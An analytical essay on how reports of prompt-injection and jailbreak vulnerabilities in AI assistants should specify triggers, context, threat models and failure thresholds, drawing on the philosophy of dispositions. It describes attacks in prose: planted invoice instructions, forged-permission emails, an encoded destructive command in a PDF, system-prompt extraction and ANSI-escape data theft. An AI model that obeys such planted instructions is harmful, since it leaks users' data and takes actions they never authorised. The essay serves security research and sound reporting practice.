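# Specifying triggering conditions in reports of AI system vulnerabilities

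## What does a report of an AI vulnerability contain?

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner did not authorise. A vulnerability report describes such a weakness to people who can act on it. Researchers have written these reports about ordinary software for decades, and they now write them about systems that run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They often claim that a system "is vulnerable to prompt injection". Prompt injection, named in 2022, is an attack in which text from an attacker makes a language model follow instructions that its user or operator did not authorise.

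How much a reader learns from a claim that an AI system is vulnerable depends on the details reported with it. A language model's output varies with all the text it receives, the tools connected to it and, to some extent, chance, so the same product can fail in one office and work in another.

### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It generates longer text by repeating this step. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by sending email or running code.

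For an assistant that handles a company's email, the developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the user types a request. A program around the model joins the two into one text and passes it to the model, which produces, token by token, either an answer or a call to a tool, such as one that opens a message. If the model calls that tool, the program opens the message, adds its contents to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. By then the text holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's reasoning, and anything strangers wrote in the opened messages.

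Developers use role tags to label each stretch of text a model reads as system text, user text, tool output or the model's own reasoning, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. System text is meant to outrank user text, and the model should use tool output as information without following instructions in it. Models learn this ranking in training, and no mechanism inside the model enforces it. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is only ever the "next token".

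David C titled that post in response to a common comparison between this flaw and the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes this comparison. David C accepts that the two look alike but thinks the likeness misleads people about the remedy. Database developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database engine never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. David C therefore prefers to call it an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with real authority that an outsider can talk into using that authority on the outsider's behalf, and doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.

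### Injection and jailbreaks

In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in material the system will read, such as an email, a web page or a file. The attacker needs no access to the system itself, only the ability to alter something the model takes in, which NIST calls resource control. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening software approves it. Some evaluators call the attack agent hijacking when it makes an agent take a harmful action.

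In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions, perhaps to extract the system prompt or misuse a tool.

A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to give output its developer meant it to refuse. A jailbreak is defined by the forbidden output and an injection by instructions from someone without the authority to give them, so a single message can be both. The terms have never been used consistently. An earlier version of OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The user is the adversary in a jailbreak but often the victim in an indirect injection, so a report that uses the wrong term may lead a vendor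 to start by defending against the wrong person.

### An invoice with an instruction in it

Suppose a bookkeeper has an email assistant of the kind described above. A supplier's invoice arrives, and she asks the assistant to summarise it. Someone has slipped a sentence into the invoice with an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The assistant writes a perfectly good summary and also sends the copy. (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, build many of their examples on an invoice like this one.)

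The *trigger* is the input or event that sets off the failure. In this example, it is the doctored invoice, at the moment the assistant opens it. The *context* is the set of standing circumstances that also affect whether the failure occurs. The assistant must have a tool for sending mail and permission to use it on outside addresses, and the bookkeeper must have asked for something that leads the assistant to open the invoice. The model version, its settings, anything the assistant has stored in memory from earlier sessions, and the protections around the assistant can also change the outcome. The trigger and context together are the *triggering conditions*, everything that must hold for the failure to occur.

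Another reason to include the user's task in the context is that nobody can tell from the planted sentence alone whether something went wrong. If the bookkeeper had asked the assistant to carry out the instructions on the invoice, sending the copy would have been obedience, or at least a much less clear failure. Chang and colleagues, who sort injections along nine dimensions, make a similar point about the sender. An email asking for details of a share offering may be routine from a colleague and an attack from anyone else.

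The line between trigger and context is not always clear. In another of their invoices, the planted instruction applies only if the user asks to pay, so the later payment request is arguably part of the trigger. Whether a condition is classed as trigger or context matters little, as long as the tester writes it down.

A *safeguard* is a protection around the model. The company might run a classifier, a smaller AI system that scans incoming mail for planted instructions. It might bar the assistant from sending to outside addresses, or make it ask the bookkeeper before sending anything. A classifier can miss planted instructions, and an attacker can reword them to get past it. The bar on outside addresses is ordinary code, so it holds even if the model follows the instructions in the invoice. For this reason, David C wants designers to put more of their effort into such safeguards. With a safeguard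 like this, the model can fail without the whole system failing, so a claim about "the assistant" could refer to either.

A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether the attack worked. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), counts an attack as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task. For the invoice, a short script could check the sent mail for a message to the outside address. The script would ignore a draft that was never sent, which may be right. It would also miss a different attack from Chang and colleagues, in which the planted instruction makes the assistant report a total of $50 on a $500 invoice, because that attack gives the bookkeeper a false figure without sending any email.

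A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, controls and can spend. The invoice attacker wants copies of the company's documents, controls the wording of one attachment, and has no influence over what the bookkeeper asks. What the attacker knows is more open. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, separate white-box attackers, who have the model's weights and can design an attack from them, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and watch the outputs. Someone who mails a single invoice blind has less than either, since the only output that ever comes back is the stolen copy. Someone who buys the same assistant and rehearses on it first is a good deal more dangerous. (If the assistant forwards a clean invoice by mistake, with no attacker anywhere, Villa and colleagues would class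 that as a problem of safety and not of security.)

The last element is the *threshold*, the frequency or severity of failure at which a system counts as vulnerable. Systems normally choose each token partly at random, so the same doctored invoice can trick the assistant on one attempt and not on the next. The assistant therefore forwards some fraction of doctored invoices, and somebody has to decide what fraction is too many. One in a thousand might be tolerable if the assistant only forwards copies of lunch receipts, but not if the planted instruction makes it pay the invoice.

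### Who reads the claim

A researcher who finds a weakness may report it privately to the vendor. Anthropic, for instance, takes reports of possible jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model through HackerOne, a platform for such submissions. An engineer at the vendor then has to reproduce the failure, find its cause, and decide how soon to fix it. In *What is SSVC?*, its guide to ranking vulnerabilities, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University lists four options for when to act: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. Sometimes the report goes to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, whose staff decide whether to decline the case, track it or bring the affected vendors together, and later whether to publish.

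Benchmarks and system cards have a wider readership. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that evaluators can run on many systems, and a system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests. Each CAISI test pairs a legitimate task from the user, such as summarising an invoice, with an injection task that the attacker wants done. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks or attack goals that the judge counts as successes. They have to specify which of the two they are counting. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which Willison quotes, covered around 600 injection scenarios, including email management, and gave separate scores with and without safeguards. People mostly read such documents to make a choice, such as which model to build on or whether to give a model access to company email at all.

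The public vulnerability record is an entry in an open catalogue, usually under an identifier such as a CVE number. Its main readers are deployers, who run the product and must decide whether and how soon to apply a fix. CERT/CC describes a developer whose product includes a library with a known vulnerability but never uses the vulnerable part. The library's supplier probably wants to release a patch quickly, but the developer probably has little to worry about. Similarly, an office that has switched off its assistant's mail-sending tool probably has little to worry about from the invoice, but it will only realise this if the record mentions the tool.

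Governments also act on claims of vulnerabilities. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordering the controls gave no specifics, the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic had reviewed a report that it only believed to be the basis of the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended on 30 June, traced the order to Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the report, came closer to describing a trigger in remarks that Willison quotes.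 She said that the model refused to review code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code, and that they then turned its output into test scripts partly by hand.

Nearly all of this comes from the vendor or from someone the vendor consulted, and officials may have known more than they put in the letter. But if Anthropic's account is right, the company had to comply with an order while guessing which failure had prompted it. It also had no shared threshold of severity to appeal to. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, narrow harmful ones, and universal ones that unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour, but it acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

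### Two claims about one assistant

Suppose a tester tries the doctored invoice on the bookkeeper's assistant and writes:

> The email assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection.

This is an *unqualified claim*. It has no triggering conditions and no threshold. Now suppose the tester writes this instead (the product and the figures are invented):

> Version 3.1 of the assistant, on default settings and with empty memory, forwarded an invoice to an outside address in 12 of 100 runs. In each run, a user asked for a summary of the invoice, which came from an outside sender and contained one visible sentence instructing the assistant to forward it. The assistant could send mail to any address without confirmation. The vendor's mail classifier was on. The attacker knew which product the company used but had not tuned the wording to it, and had one attempt per run. A script counted a run as a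 success if the assistant sent a copy of the invoice to the attacker's address. The tester considers the assistant vulnerable if more than 1 run in 100 succeeds. With outside addresses blocked, the assistant sent no copies out in a further 100 runs.

| Reader and decision | Unqualified claim | Specified claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's engineer: what to fix, and how soon | Enough to write back and ask for details | Enough to reproduce the failure, rank it, and later check that a fix worked |
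| Buyer: which assistant to choose | Very little, since rival assistants also read outside mail | A comparison with any rival that someone tested under the same conditions |
| Deployer: whether to change the installation | General caution about mail from strangers | Bar outside addresses today, or do nothing if the sending tool is already off |
| Coordinator: whether to publish | Keep track of the report and wait | Publish an entry with the affected version and settings, or decline with a reason |

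A deployer cannot tell from the longer claim, for example, what would happen if the attacker bought the assistant, rehearsed on it and then sent fifty invoices, or if the bookkeeper asked for a payment instead of a summary. But the deployer can see that the tester tried neither, and can ask for those tests before connecting the assistant to the company's bank account.

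## Does calling a system vulnerable say anything without the conditions?

"The email assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection" has the same form as "the glass is fragile". Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property that shows itself under certain conditions. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and an assistant can be vulnerable without ever being attacked. Calling a glass fragile is useful even when no conditions are listed, because people then handle it with more care. Anyone who claims that "vulnerable" does need stated conditions therefore has to explain the difference. Whether it needs them depends largely on whether the speaker means that some injection can work or that injections work easily.

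The simplest account of a disposition is a conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives a version in which an object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case. C is the stimulus and M is the response. A glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break if someone struck it. For the bookkeeper's assistant, C might be "it opens the doctored invoice" and M might be "it sends a copy to the attacker".

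Anyone who applies this analysis must first choose a triggering condition C, and "prompt injection" covers many. A blunt command in an invoice and a forged email thread are both injections, but an assistant may obey one and ignore the other. The analysis also allows only a yes or no answer. If the assistant forwards the same invoice in 12 runs out of 100, neither "it would forward the invoice" nor "it would not" describes its behavior well.

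### Finks and masks

Philosophers mostly gave up on the simple analysis for a different reason. In 1994 C. B. Martin described a dead electrical wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just before contact. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, so by the simple analysis it is live, even though it is actually dead until the device acts. The device can also run in reverse and make a live wire dead at the moment of contact.

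An office could easily set up its assistant with a reverse fink, a mechanism that removes a vulnerability when something is about to trigger it. Suppose a monitor scans each email and sends any in which it detects a planted instruction to a more resistant model. The usual model would have obeyed the instruction, but a tester who emails an invoice containing one sees no failure, because the more resistant model reads it instead.

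A *mask* leaves the disposition in place and interrupts its effects. The standard example, due to Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, is a fragile glass in protective packing. The glass would not break if someone struck it, yet most people would still call it fragile. *Teleological Dispositions* retells another of Bird's cases, in which an antidote stops a poison from killing someone who has already swallowed it.

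A safeguard that blocks a susceptible model's output hides the susceptibility. Barring outside addresses leaves the model inside the bookkeeper's assistant exactly as susceptible as before. The company will find this out if somebody lifts the restriction, or if an attacker asks for something it does not cover.

David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* amends the simple analysis to say that an object is disposed to M when C if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C happened and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to M. This deals with finks. If B is the everyday model's trained weights, the model counts as susceptible even though the monitor always swaps it out. It does not deal with masks, since the glass in the box keeps its molecular structure but doesn't break. For masks, Lewis recommended specifying the stimulus more fully and saying that the glass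 is disposed to break when struck *without packing*. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen go further and deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. Their critics reply that an identical unpacked glass plainly is, and that packing does not change a glass.

Even if the critics are right about glasses, they may be wrong about security. A footnote in Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* discusses Jennifer McKitrick's example of a city, whose vulnerability to attack depends partly on the defences outside its borders and on where the enemy is. In that sense the company's assistant is not vulnerable to this theft, though the model inside it is susceptible. The sentence "the assistant is vulnerable" could therefore be true or false, depending on whether "vulnerable" is meant in that sense. Everyone in the dispute could agree that the model follows the instruction and that no copy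 leaves the office when outside addresses are barred, because that statement mentions the safeguard.

### How many cases, and who picks them

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), argue that no single conditional can capture what a disposition is, even one revised to handle finks and masks. One of their reasons is that dispositions come in degrees (champagne glasses are more fragile than tumblers), whereas a conditional is just true or false. They propose that an object is disposed to M in conditions C if it would M in a *suitable proportion* of C-cases. A C-case is a scenario in which C holds, specified in every detail that could affect the outcome. What proportion is suitable depends partly on the context of the conversation.

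This fits language models much better. The tester's 12 runs in 100 is an estimate of such a proportion, for one invoice and one installation. Using "vulnerable" this way also requires someone to specify the set of cases to count over and the threshold, which is the share of failures that is enough.

Specifying the set of cases is hard even in theory. There are infinitely many ways to strike a glass, just as there are infinitely many emails, and there is no obvious way to say what fraction of the strikes break it. A tester who uses mostly crude attacks will get a different proportion from one who uses subtle ones, and there is no single population of injections for either to sample. Vetter adds in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that the proposal works only if the description of each case is complete. No vulnerability report will ever be that complete, so its writer has to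 judge which conditions are likely to matter.

Vetter's own view seems at first to support calling a system vulnerable without stating conditions. She thinks that a disposition is defined by its response alone, without reference to a stimulus. Something is fragile if it can break easily, whether from a blow, a soprano's voice or a change in temperature. By analogy, a system could be vulnerable simply because it can easily end up following an attacker's instructions, and a report would not have to name a trigger.

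But Vetter also distinguishes "fragile" from "breakable". A steel bridge that breaks once was breakable, but not necessarily fragile, since a fragile thing has to break in enough of the relevant cases, and in more of them than sturdier things do. "Vulnerable to prompt injection" can be read either way. If it is read like "breakable", one successful injection proves it, and it may be true of every agent. If it is read like "fragile", the claim is substantial, but establishing it requires running a range of cases and deciding how many failures are enough. A reader can therefore take an unqualified claim in the stronger sense when the tester has proved only the weaker one.

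Vetter suggests measuring fragility by taking a finite set of cases, with circumstances as varied as possible, and counting those in which the object breaks. She compares Ann, who gets angry every time someone shouts at her and never otherwise, with Betty, who sometimes gets angry when people shout, stare, ask her to wait or forget her dessert. Even if they get angry equally often overall, Betty is more irascible, and a warning about her is more useful because her anger is harder to avoid. An assistant that always obeys forged email threads and nothing else is like Ann, while one that occasionally obeys an instruction in an invoice, a web page or a calendar entry is like Betty.

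The comparison fails once there is an attacker, because attackers search for the email that works, while nobody searches for the particular remark that will enrage Ann. Manley and Wasserman's example of a concrete block is closer to security. The block survives nearly everything but shatters if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle and force. They and Vetter agree that such a block is not fragile, but an engineer protecting it from a saboteur who knows about the corner should not be reassured by that.

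Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) show how large the effect can be in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They gave an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read-only requests, such as to summarise new messages about training, and planted emails falsely claiming that the assistant already had permission to reply. Emails written in advance got the assistant to send something in 0.67% of cases. When a second model rewrote the emails in light of the assistant's responses, in three separate runs of up to 15 rounds per scenario, the assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios. The "suitable proportion" for this assistant is under 1% or nearly 97%, depending on who writes the emails and how many tries they get, so it can't be determined without a stated threat model.

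### A claim that is true of everything

It is plausible that every agent can be broken by at least one injection, since attackers broke all 13 models in one public competition. If so, calling an agent "vulnerable to prompt injection" in the weak sense doesn't distinguish it from any other agent.

Information theory can quantify this. Suppose a deployer knows that one of those 13 models is running in the mail system and considers them all equally likely. A statement that is true of *n* of the 13 narrows the possibilities from 13 to *n*, so it carries log₂(13/*n*) bits of information about which model it is. "Someone broke it in the competition" is true of all 13, so it carries zero bits. A statement true of seven carries about 0.9 bits, and one true of six about 1.1. A statement true of only one identifies the model and carries 3.7 bits.

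Adding conditions and a threshold can make an uninformative statement that a system is vulnerable more useful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails they had tuned against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sent them, unchanged, to three other agents. Of these emails, 92.6% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. All three agents are vulnerable, but only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 fail on more than three-quarters of the emails, which someone choosing among the three would want to know.

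"Fragile" avoids this problem because speakers already share most of the background they need. They have handled glasses, know roughly what ordinary handling involves, and know that tumblers are sturdier than champagne flutes. Many philosophers build this background into the definition, so that a fragile thing is one that would break if struck *under standard conditions*. Others object that nobody can specify those conditions without making the definition trivial ("it would break unless it didn't"). The vagueness is tolerable for glasses, but people share much less background about email assistants. One office lets its assistant send mail anywhere, another makes it ask first, and neither arrangement is standard.

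### Will some injection always work?

Thirteen models are only a sample of agents, and the next one tested might resist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a more general reason to expect that it won't. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of its context. Each norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it may be shared, such as consent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions.

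Suppose the bookkeeper's invoice contains a sentence saying that the head of accounts has approved sending a copy to the auditors. The assistant should probably send the copy if that is true, but the same sentence is an attack if it is false, and the wording may not show which it is. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a classifier for spotting injections, on 8,400 emails, half of which contained false claims of authority. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

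Their formal argument compares two states of the world in which the agent observes the same verified evidence and the same unverified claims. The action is appropriate in one state but not in the other, where an attacker has produced the unverified claims. The agent cannot tell the states apart, so it acts with the same probability *p* in both. Its chance of carrying out the attack is then *p*, and its chance of blocking the legitimate request is 1 − *p*. The two add up to one, so at least one of them is a half or more.

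The proof is correct, but its result depends almost entirely on the assumption that such a pair of states exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this. They do not claim to have shown that every deployment contains such a pair, and they point out that a trusted verifier can remove it.

It also doesn't follow that every agent is vulnerable. An agent that refuses every request it cannot verify has *p* = 0 and is immune to these attacks. It will annoy people, to a degree that depends on how often legitimate requests occur, which the theorem does not specify. Suppose that 1,000 invoices a year claim prior approval for sending a copy outside the company, and that 10 of the claims are forged. An assistant that always complies sends out 10 stolen documents, while one that never complies sends none but blocks 990 legitimate copies. An assistant that asks the bookkeeper each time can avoid nearly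 all of both errors if she knows the answer, but she would have to answer 1,000 questions and may stop reading them carefully within a few months. The theorem rules out an agent that handles all of these requests correctly without checking any of them.

The 96.7% result also depends on a setup that a designer could change. The assistant was instructed to use the sending tool directly and not to ask the user first, and the attacking model had read those instructions. Most of the successful emails contained a forged earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as genuine. A designer could instruct the assistant to accept permission only from what the user types. The assistant would then disregard real permission given in an old email thread, but that seems a modest loss, since the user can always give it again.

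Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also told the attacking model to stop inventing quotes and prior agreements and to rely on persuasion, for example by describing the harm that would follow if nobody replied. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but reached a 79.0% success rate on GPT-5.2, although the attacking model did not always follow these instructions.

The argument makes it likely that a useful agent with few means of checking what it reads will fall for at least one attack. This supports the premise of the triviality argument for a large class of agents, but only if "vulnerable" means breakable. Applying the theorem to a real agent also requires specifying triggering conditions: what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls, and which norm determines whether the action was appropriate.

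### What one success proves

The bare claim that a system is vulnerable still has considerable value. If a vendor advertises an assistant that outsiders cannot talk into sending mail, the claim is refuted once an outsider gets it to forward a single invoice, whether the attack works one time in two or one time in ten thousand. No number of failed attacks could have proved the vendor right.

A report of a single failure can also reveal a whole class of faults. An engineer who learns that the assistant once mistook a forged quotation for the user's own words does not need a success rate to start work. She can check how the assistant handles quoted text everywhere, including in places the attacker never tried.

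People also often have to take precautions before they have measurements. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition (how likely the response is under given conditions) from its robustness (how wide a range of conditions produces it). They think it can be right to call a dog aggressive as a precaution even if it is only weakly disposed to attack. A parent would pick up their child without first finding out how likely an attack is. Similarly, if an assistant with access to a company's bank account has obeyed one stranger, suspending that access for a day while someone investigates is a small disruption compared with the loss it could prevent.

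A bare claim of vulnerability can still be useful despite the zero-bit argument. Learning that all 13 models were successfully attacked does not help a buyer choose between them, but it does show that choosing well will not be enough and that some of the budget should go on safeguards outside the model. The figure of zero also applies only to readers who already knew the result of the competition. Someone who thought half the models were immune would learn a lot from hearing that a particular one was not.

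A single success can mislead, though. Harding and Sharadin (2024) show this for capabilities in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every word at random. Given enough time, UNIFORM will produce a correct proof, but nobody should conclude that it can do mathematics. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as directed at the task. To test that explanation, one changes something relevant in the input to see whether the output changes, then something irrelevant to see whether it stays the same.

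Testers of injections need the same check, because an assistant can do what an attacker wanted for reasons unrelated to the attacker. Philosophers of dispositions call this mimicking. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish seems fragile because a man who hates the sound of styrofoam tears it up whenever someone strikes it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an assistant running on Llama 3.3 70B when the user had asked only for a summary. It sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority, but also to 49.8% of nearly identical emails that claimed no authority and merely said that an automated reply would be fine. Most of the failures would probably have happened without the false claim, so fixing the assistant's trust in false authority would have prevented few of them.

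Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. They treat the system prompt, the sampling settings and any content filters as background conditions, though they allow that a feature that stays fixed in every evaluation may as well be part of the model. In a vulnerability report, then, one successful attack refutes a claim of immunity only for the system that the tester attacked. An attack that works on the model alone, for example, does not refute a vendor's claim that the product is safe with its mail classifier on.

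The parallel is not exact, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can add may look for the conditions that bring out its best, while an attacker can vary only some of the conditions. Harding and Sharadin's notion of a deployment-specific ability fits security better. Testing for such an ability means holding fixed whatever the developer controls and varying only what a user can change, which in a web application is mostly the wording of the prompt. They also suggest that for harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, a model's success in a single situation may be enough to cause concern.

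Whether the bare claim is useful therefore depends on the decision. It is enough for someone judging a promise that a system is immune, for a designer deciding whether to rely on the model to follow instructions, and for an owner who can easily switch something off until more is known. It is close to useless for ranking products, deciding which faults to fix first, or checking whether a fix worked. A regulator can justify a short precautionary pause with one credible report of a successful attack, but needs evidence that a product is worse under comparable conditions to place a lasting restriction on it and not its rivals.

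Someone who has seen an attack succeed may not know which details mattered, but they know what they sent, to which product, and what came back. Not knowing the full set of triggering conditions is a good reason to publish a short report early, but that report should still include the conditions that held at the time.

### "Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets"

In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (November 2026), Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini reported the largest test so far of whether models leak secrets from their system prompts. They put a secret code in the system prompt of each of 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, and had an AI agent try to extract it. The agent got the code from 296 models.

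Someone who reads only the headline learns a proportion and a type of failure. The rest is in the paper:

| Condition missing from the headline | What the paper supplies |
| --- | --- |
| Which models | OpenRouter's catalogue of text models as of 6 October 2026, including old models and small ones for role-play |
| What secret | One random 16-character code, with nothing to suggest that it was a password or anyone's data |
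| What protected it | An instruction in the system prompt never to reveal the code in any form |
| Who attacked | A user of the chat, played by an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a researcher steering it |
| How many tries | As many as the campaign allowed, with new techniques for the models that held out |
| What counted as a leak | The exact code in a reply, at least once |
| What was out of scope | Tools, stored memory, planted documents and outside safeguards |

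The subtitle mentions a "capture-the-flag study", and the abstract states several of the limits plainly, but more people see a headline than read an abstract. "Leak" in the present tense suggests a habit, while the study shows that each of the 296 models leaked once. Serpa and colleagues did not repeat attempts, so they have no leak rate for any model. In Vetter's terms, they showed that these models are breakable. Some may well be fragile too, since 116 of them revealed the code after a single message asking for a translation, even though the system prompt explicitly prohibited translation.

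The proportion depends on which models one counts and how one weights them. Seventeen of the 363 models were not tested because they were unavailable, needed age verification or did not produce text. Of the other 346, 86% leaked. Each catalogue entry also has equal weight, so an obscure role-play model counts as much as one with millions of users.

The 50 models that did not leak are the interesting group for someone choosing a model. Learning that a tested model leaked gives only about 0.2 bits of information about which model it is, while learning that it did not gives about 2.8. The 50 include Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and about half are OpenAI models. A company that uses only the newest models from the largest developers could easily assume that "eight in ten" describes its own systems, when most of them did not leak. Newer models are not always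 safer, however. GPT-5 did not leak, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 did, and GPT-5.5 did not. Serpa and colleagues warn against inferring anything about one model from another, even within a family.

Failing to make a model leak is weaker evidence than a leak, since it shows only that these particular attempts failed. It is still some evidence here, because the models that resisted were put under far more pressure than those that leaked in response to the first message. In the last phase of the campaign, the researcher steered the agent through roughly 2,700 more conversations, which produced one more leak.

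A simple program could have acted as a mask in this study. A leak counted only if the exact 16-character code appeared in a reply, so a program that deleted the code from every reply would have prevented all 296 leaks without making any of the models less susceptible. An attacker who knew about the program could ask a model to write the code backwards, which the program would not detect.

Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce important rules outside the model. Developers can follow this advice without knowing the missing conditions. A single leak is enough to expose a secret, so the advice makes sense even for one of the 50 models that did not leak it. But a developer who wants to know whether an assistant running on the same model will forward invoices learns very little, because Serpa and colleagues gave the models no invoices to read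 and no way to send them.

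## What makes a prompt injection take effect?

The bookkeeper's assistant might forward one doctored invoice and ignore another because the planted sentences are worded differently. It is also possible that the bookkeeper asked for something different, that the second invoice came from a sender the assistant treats as untrusted, or that the assistant is still following a rule it stored last week. Chang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft's Security Response Center, describe nine dimensions along which injections differ.

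The scheme classifies the planted instruction together with the user's task and the system that reads the instruction. It treats the system as a black box and uses only what an outsider can observe or look up, such as which sources the system trusts, which tools it has and what it remembers. A dimension is included only if no other dimension already covers it and changing it affects which defences work. Each of the nine dimensions has two categories, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. Nine may not be the final number. An agent that listens to audio, for example, might need a tenth dimension for the medium that carries the instruction.

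### One sentence, two tasks

An instruction in a document has only the authority that the user or the system's policy gives it. The sentence in the invoice is therefore an attack if the bookkeeper asked for a summary, but may be a legitimate request if she asked the assistant to carry out the invoice's instructions. A filter that checks only the sentence cannot distinguish these two cases.

Users can also authorise only some of the instructions in a document. Chang and colleagues classify six public attacks, including a 2024 demonstration against Claude's computer-use feature. The user asked Claude to follow the setup steps in a PDF, and one step was a destructive command. Claude refused the command in plain form but ran it when the PDF gave it in encoded form with directions for decoding. The user had authorised the setup, but not damage to the computer. A report that said only that the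 user "opened a PDF" would omit the request that made this attack plausible to the model.

### The nine dimensions

| Dimension | Categories | What a report must disclose | Defence that depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted | Where the instruction arrived, and whether the system's policy trusts that source | Limits on what untrusted content can influence |
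| Fragmentation | One attacker input or several | Every input the attacker supplied | Filters that inspect each input separately |
| Presentation visibility | Visible or hidden | Which view of the material a person would have checked | Human review of sources |
| Instruction interpretability | Readable directly, or only after decoding or translation | The language or encoding, and the reviewer's assumed background | Human review and input classifiers |
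| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | The condition, and whether it held during the test | Trial runs with a masked or stand-in task |
| Agent state modification | No lasting change, or a lasting one | What the system stores, and what happened in later sessions | Controls on writing and reusing memory |
| Topic relation | Off-topic or on-topic | The user's exact request | Plans that restrict the agent's actions in advance |
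| Intended effect | Different actions, or only different content | The available tools, and what the attacker wanted changed | Checks on which tools the agent calls |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts or preserves the user's task | Whether the attacker wanted the task finished correctly | Checks that the agent gave the right answer |

Visibility and interpretability are easy to confuse. An instruction in an HTML comment is hidden on the rendered web page, but anyone who opens the page's source can read it. A string of encoded text on the page is visible, but most people cannot read it. Visibility depends on how the page is viewed, and interpretability depends on the reader. A detector that reads the full HTML will see the comment, while a detector trained mostly on English may miss an instruction in another language that the agent can interpret.

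### Instructions that wait

An injected instruction to take a harmful action is conditional if it applies only when the user's request, the user's identity or the state of the system meets some requirement, and unconditional otherwise.

Chang and colleagues judge whether an injection is conditional from the wording of its instruction alone, so even an unconditional injection has triggering conditions in the wider sense. For example, an instruction to forward an invoice does nothing unless the assistant opens the invoice and can send email. They also ignore conditions that the attacker has already met. One attack from a public competition told an agent to cancel a medical appointment whenever a sum came to a certain number, then gave it that sum. They class this attack as unconditional because the condition is bound to hold.

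Conditional injections are a problem for defences that rely on trial runs. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, the call probably came from the planted text. But an instruction that takes effect only when the user asks for a payment stays inactive in the masked run, which contains no such request. Other defences give the model a task with a known answer and raise an alarm if the model doesn't return that answer. The same instruction would also go undetected in that test.

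A careless tester would also miss the injection. Someone who opens the invoice, asks for a summary and sees nothing odd has learned only that the triggering condition was not met.

In another of the six cases, a command-line application with a built-in language model reads a spreadsheet of customers, and one cell contains a planted instruction. The instruction takes effect only when the user asks about a particular customer, Johann. The model then puts data from other rows into its answer inside an ANSI escape sequence, a string of control characters that terminal programs treat as commands, usually to set colour or cursor position. Apple's Terminal program responds to this sequence by looking up an internet address that contains the stolen data, and the lookup sends the data to the attacker.

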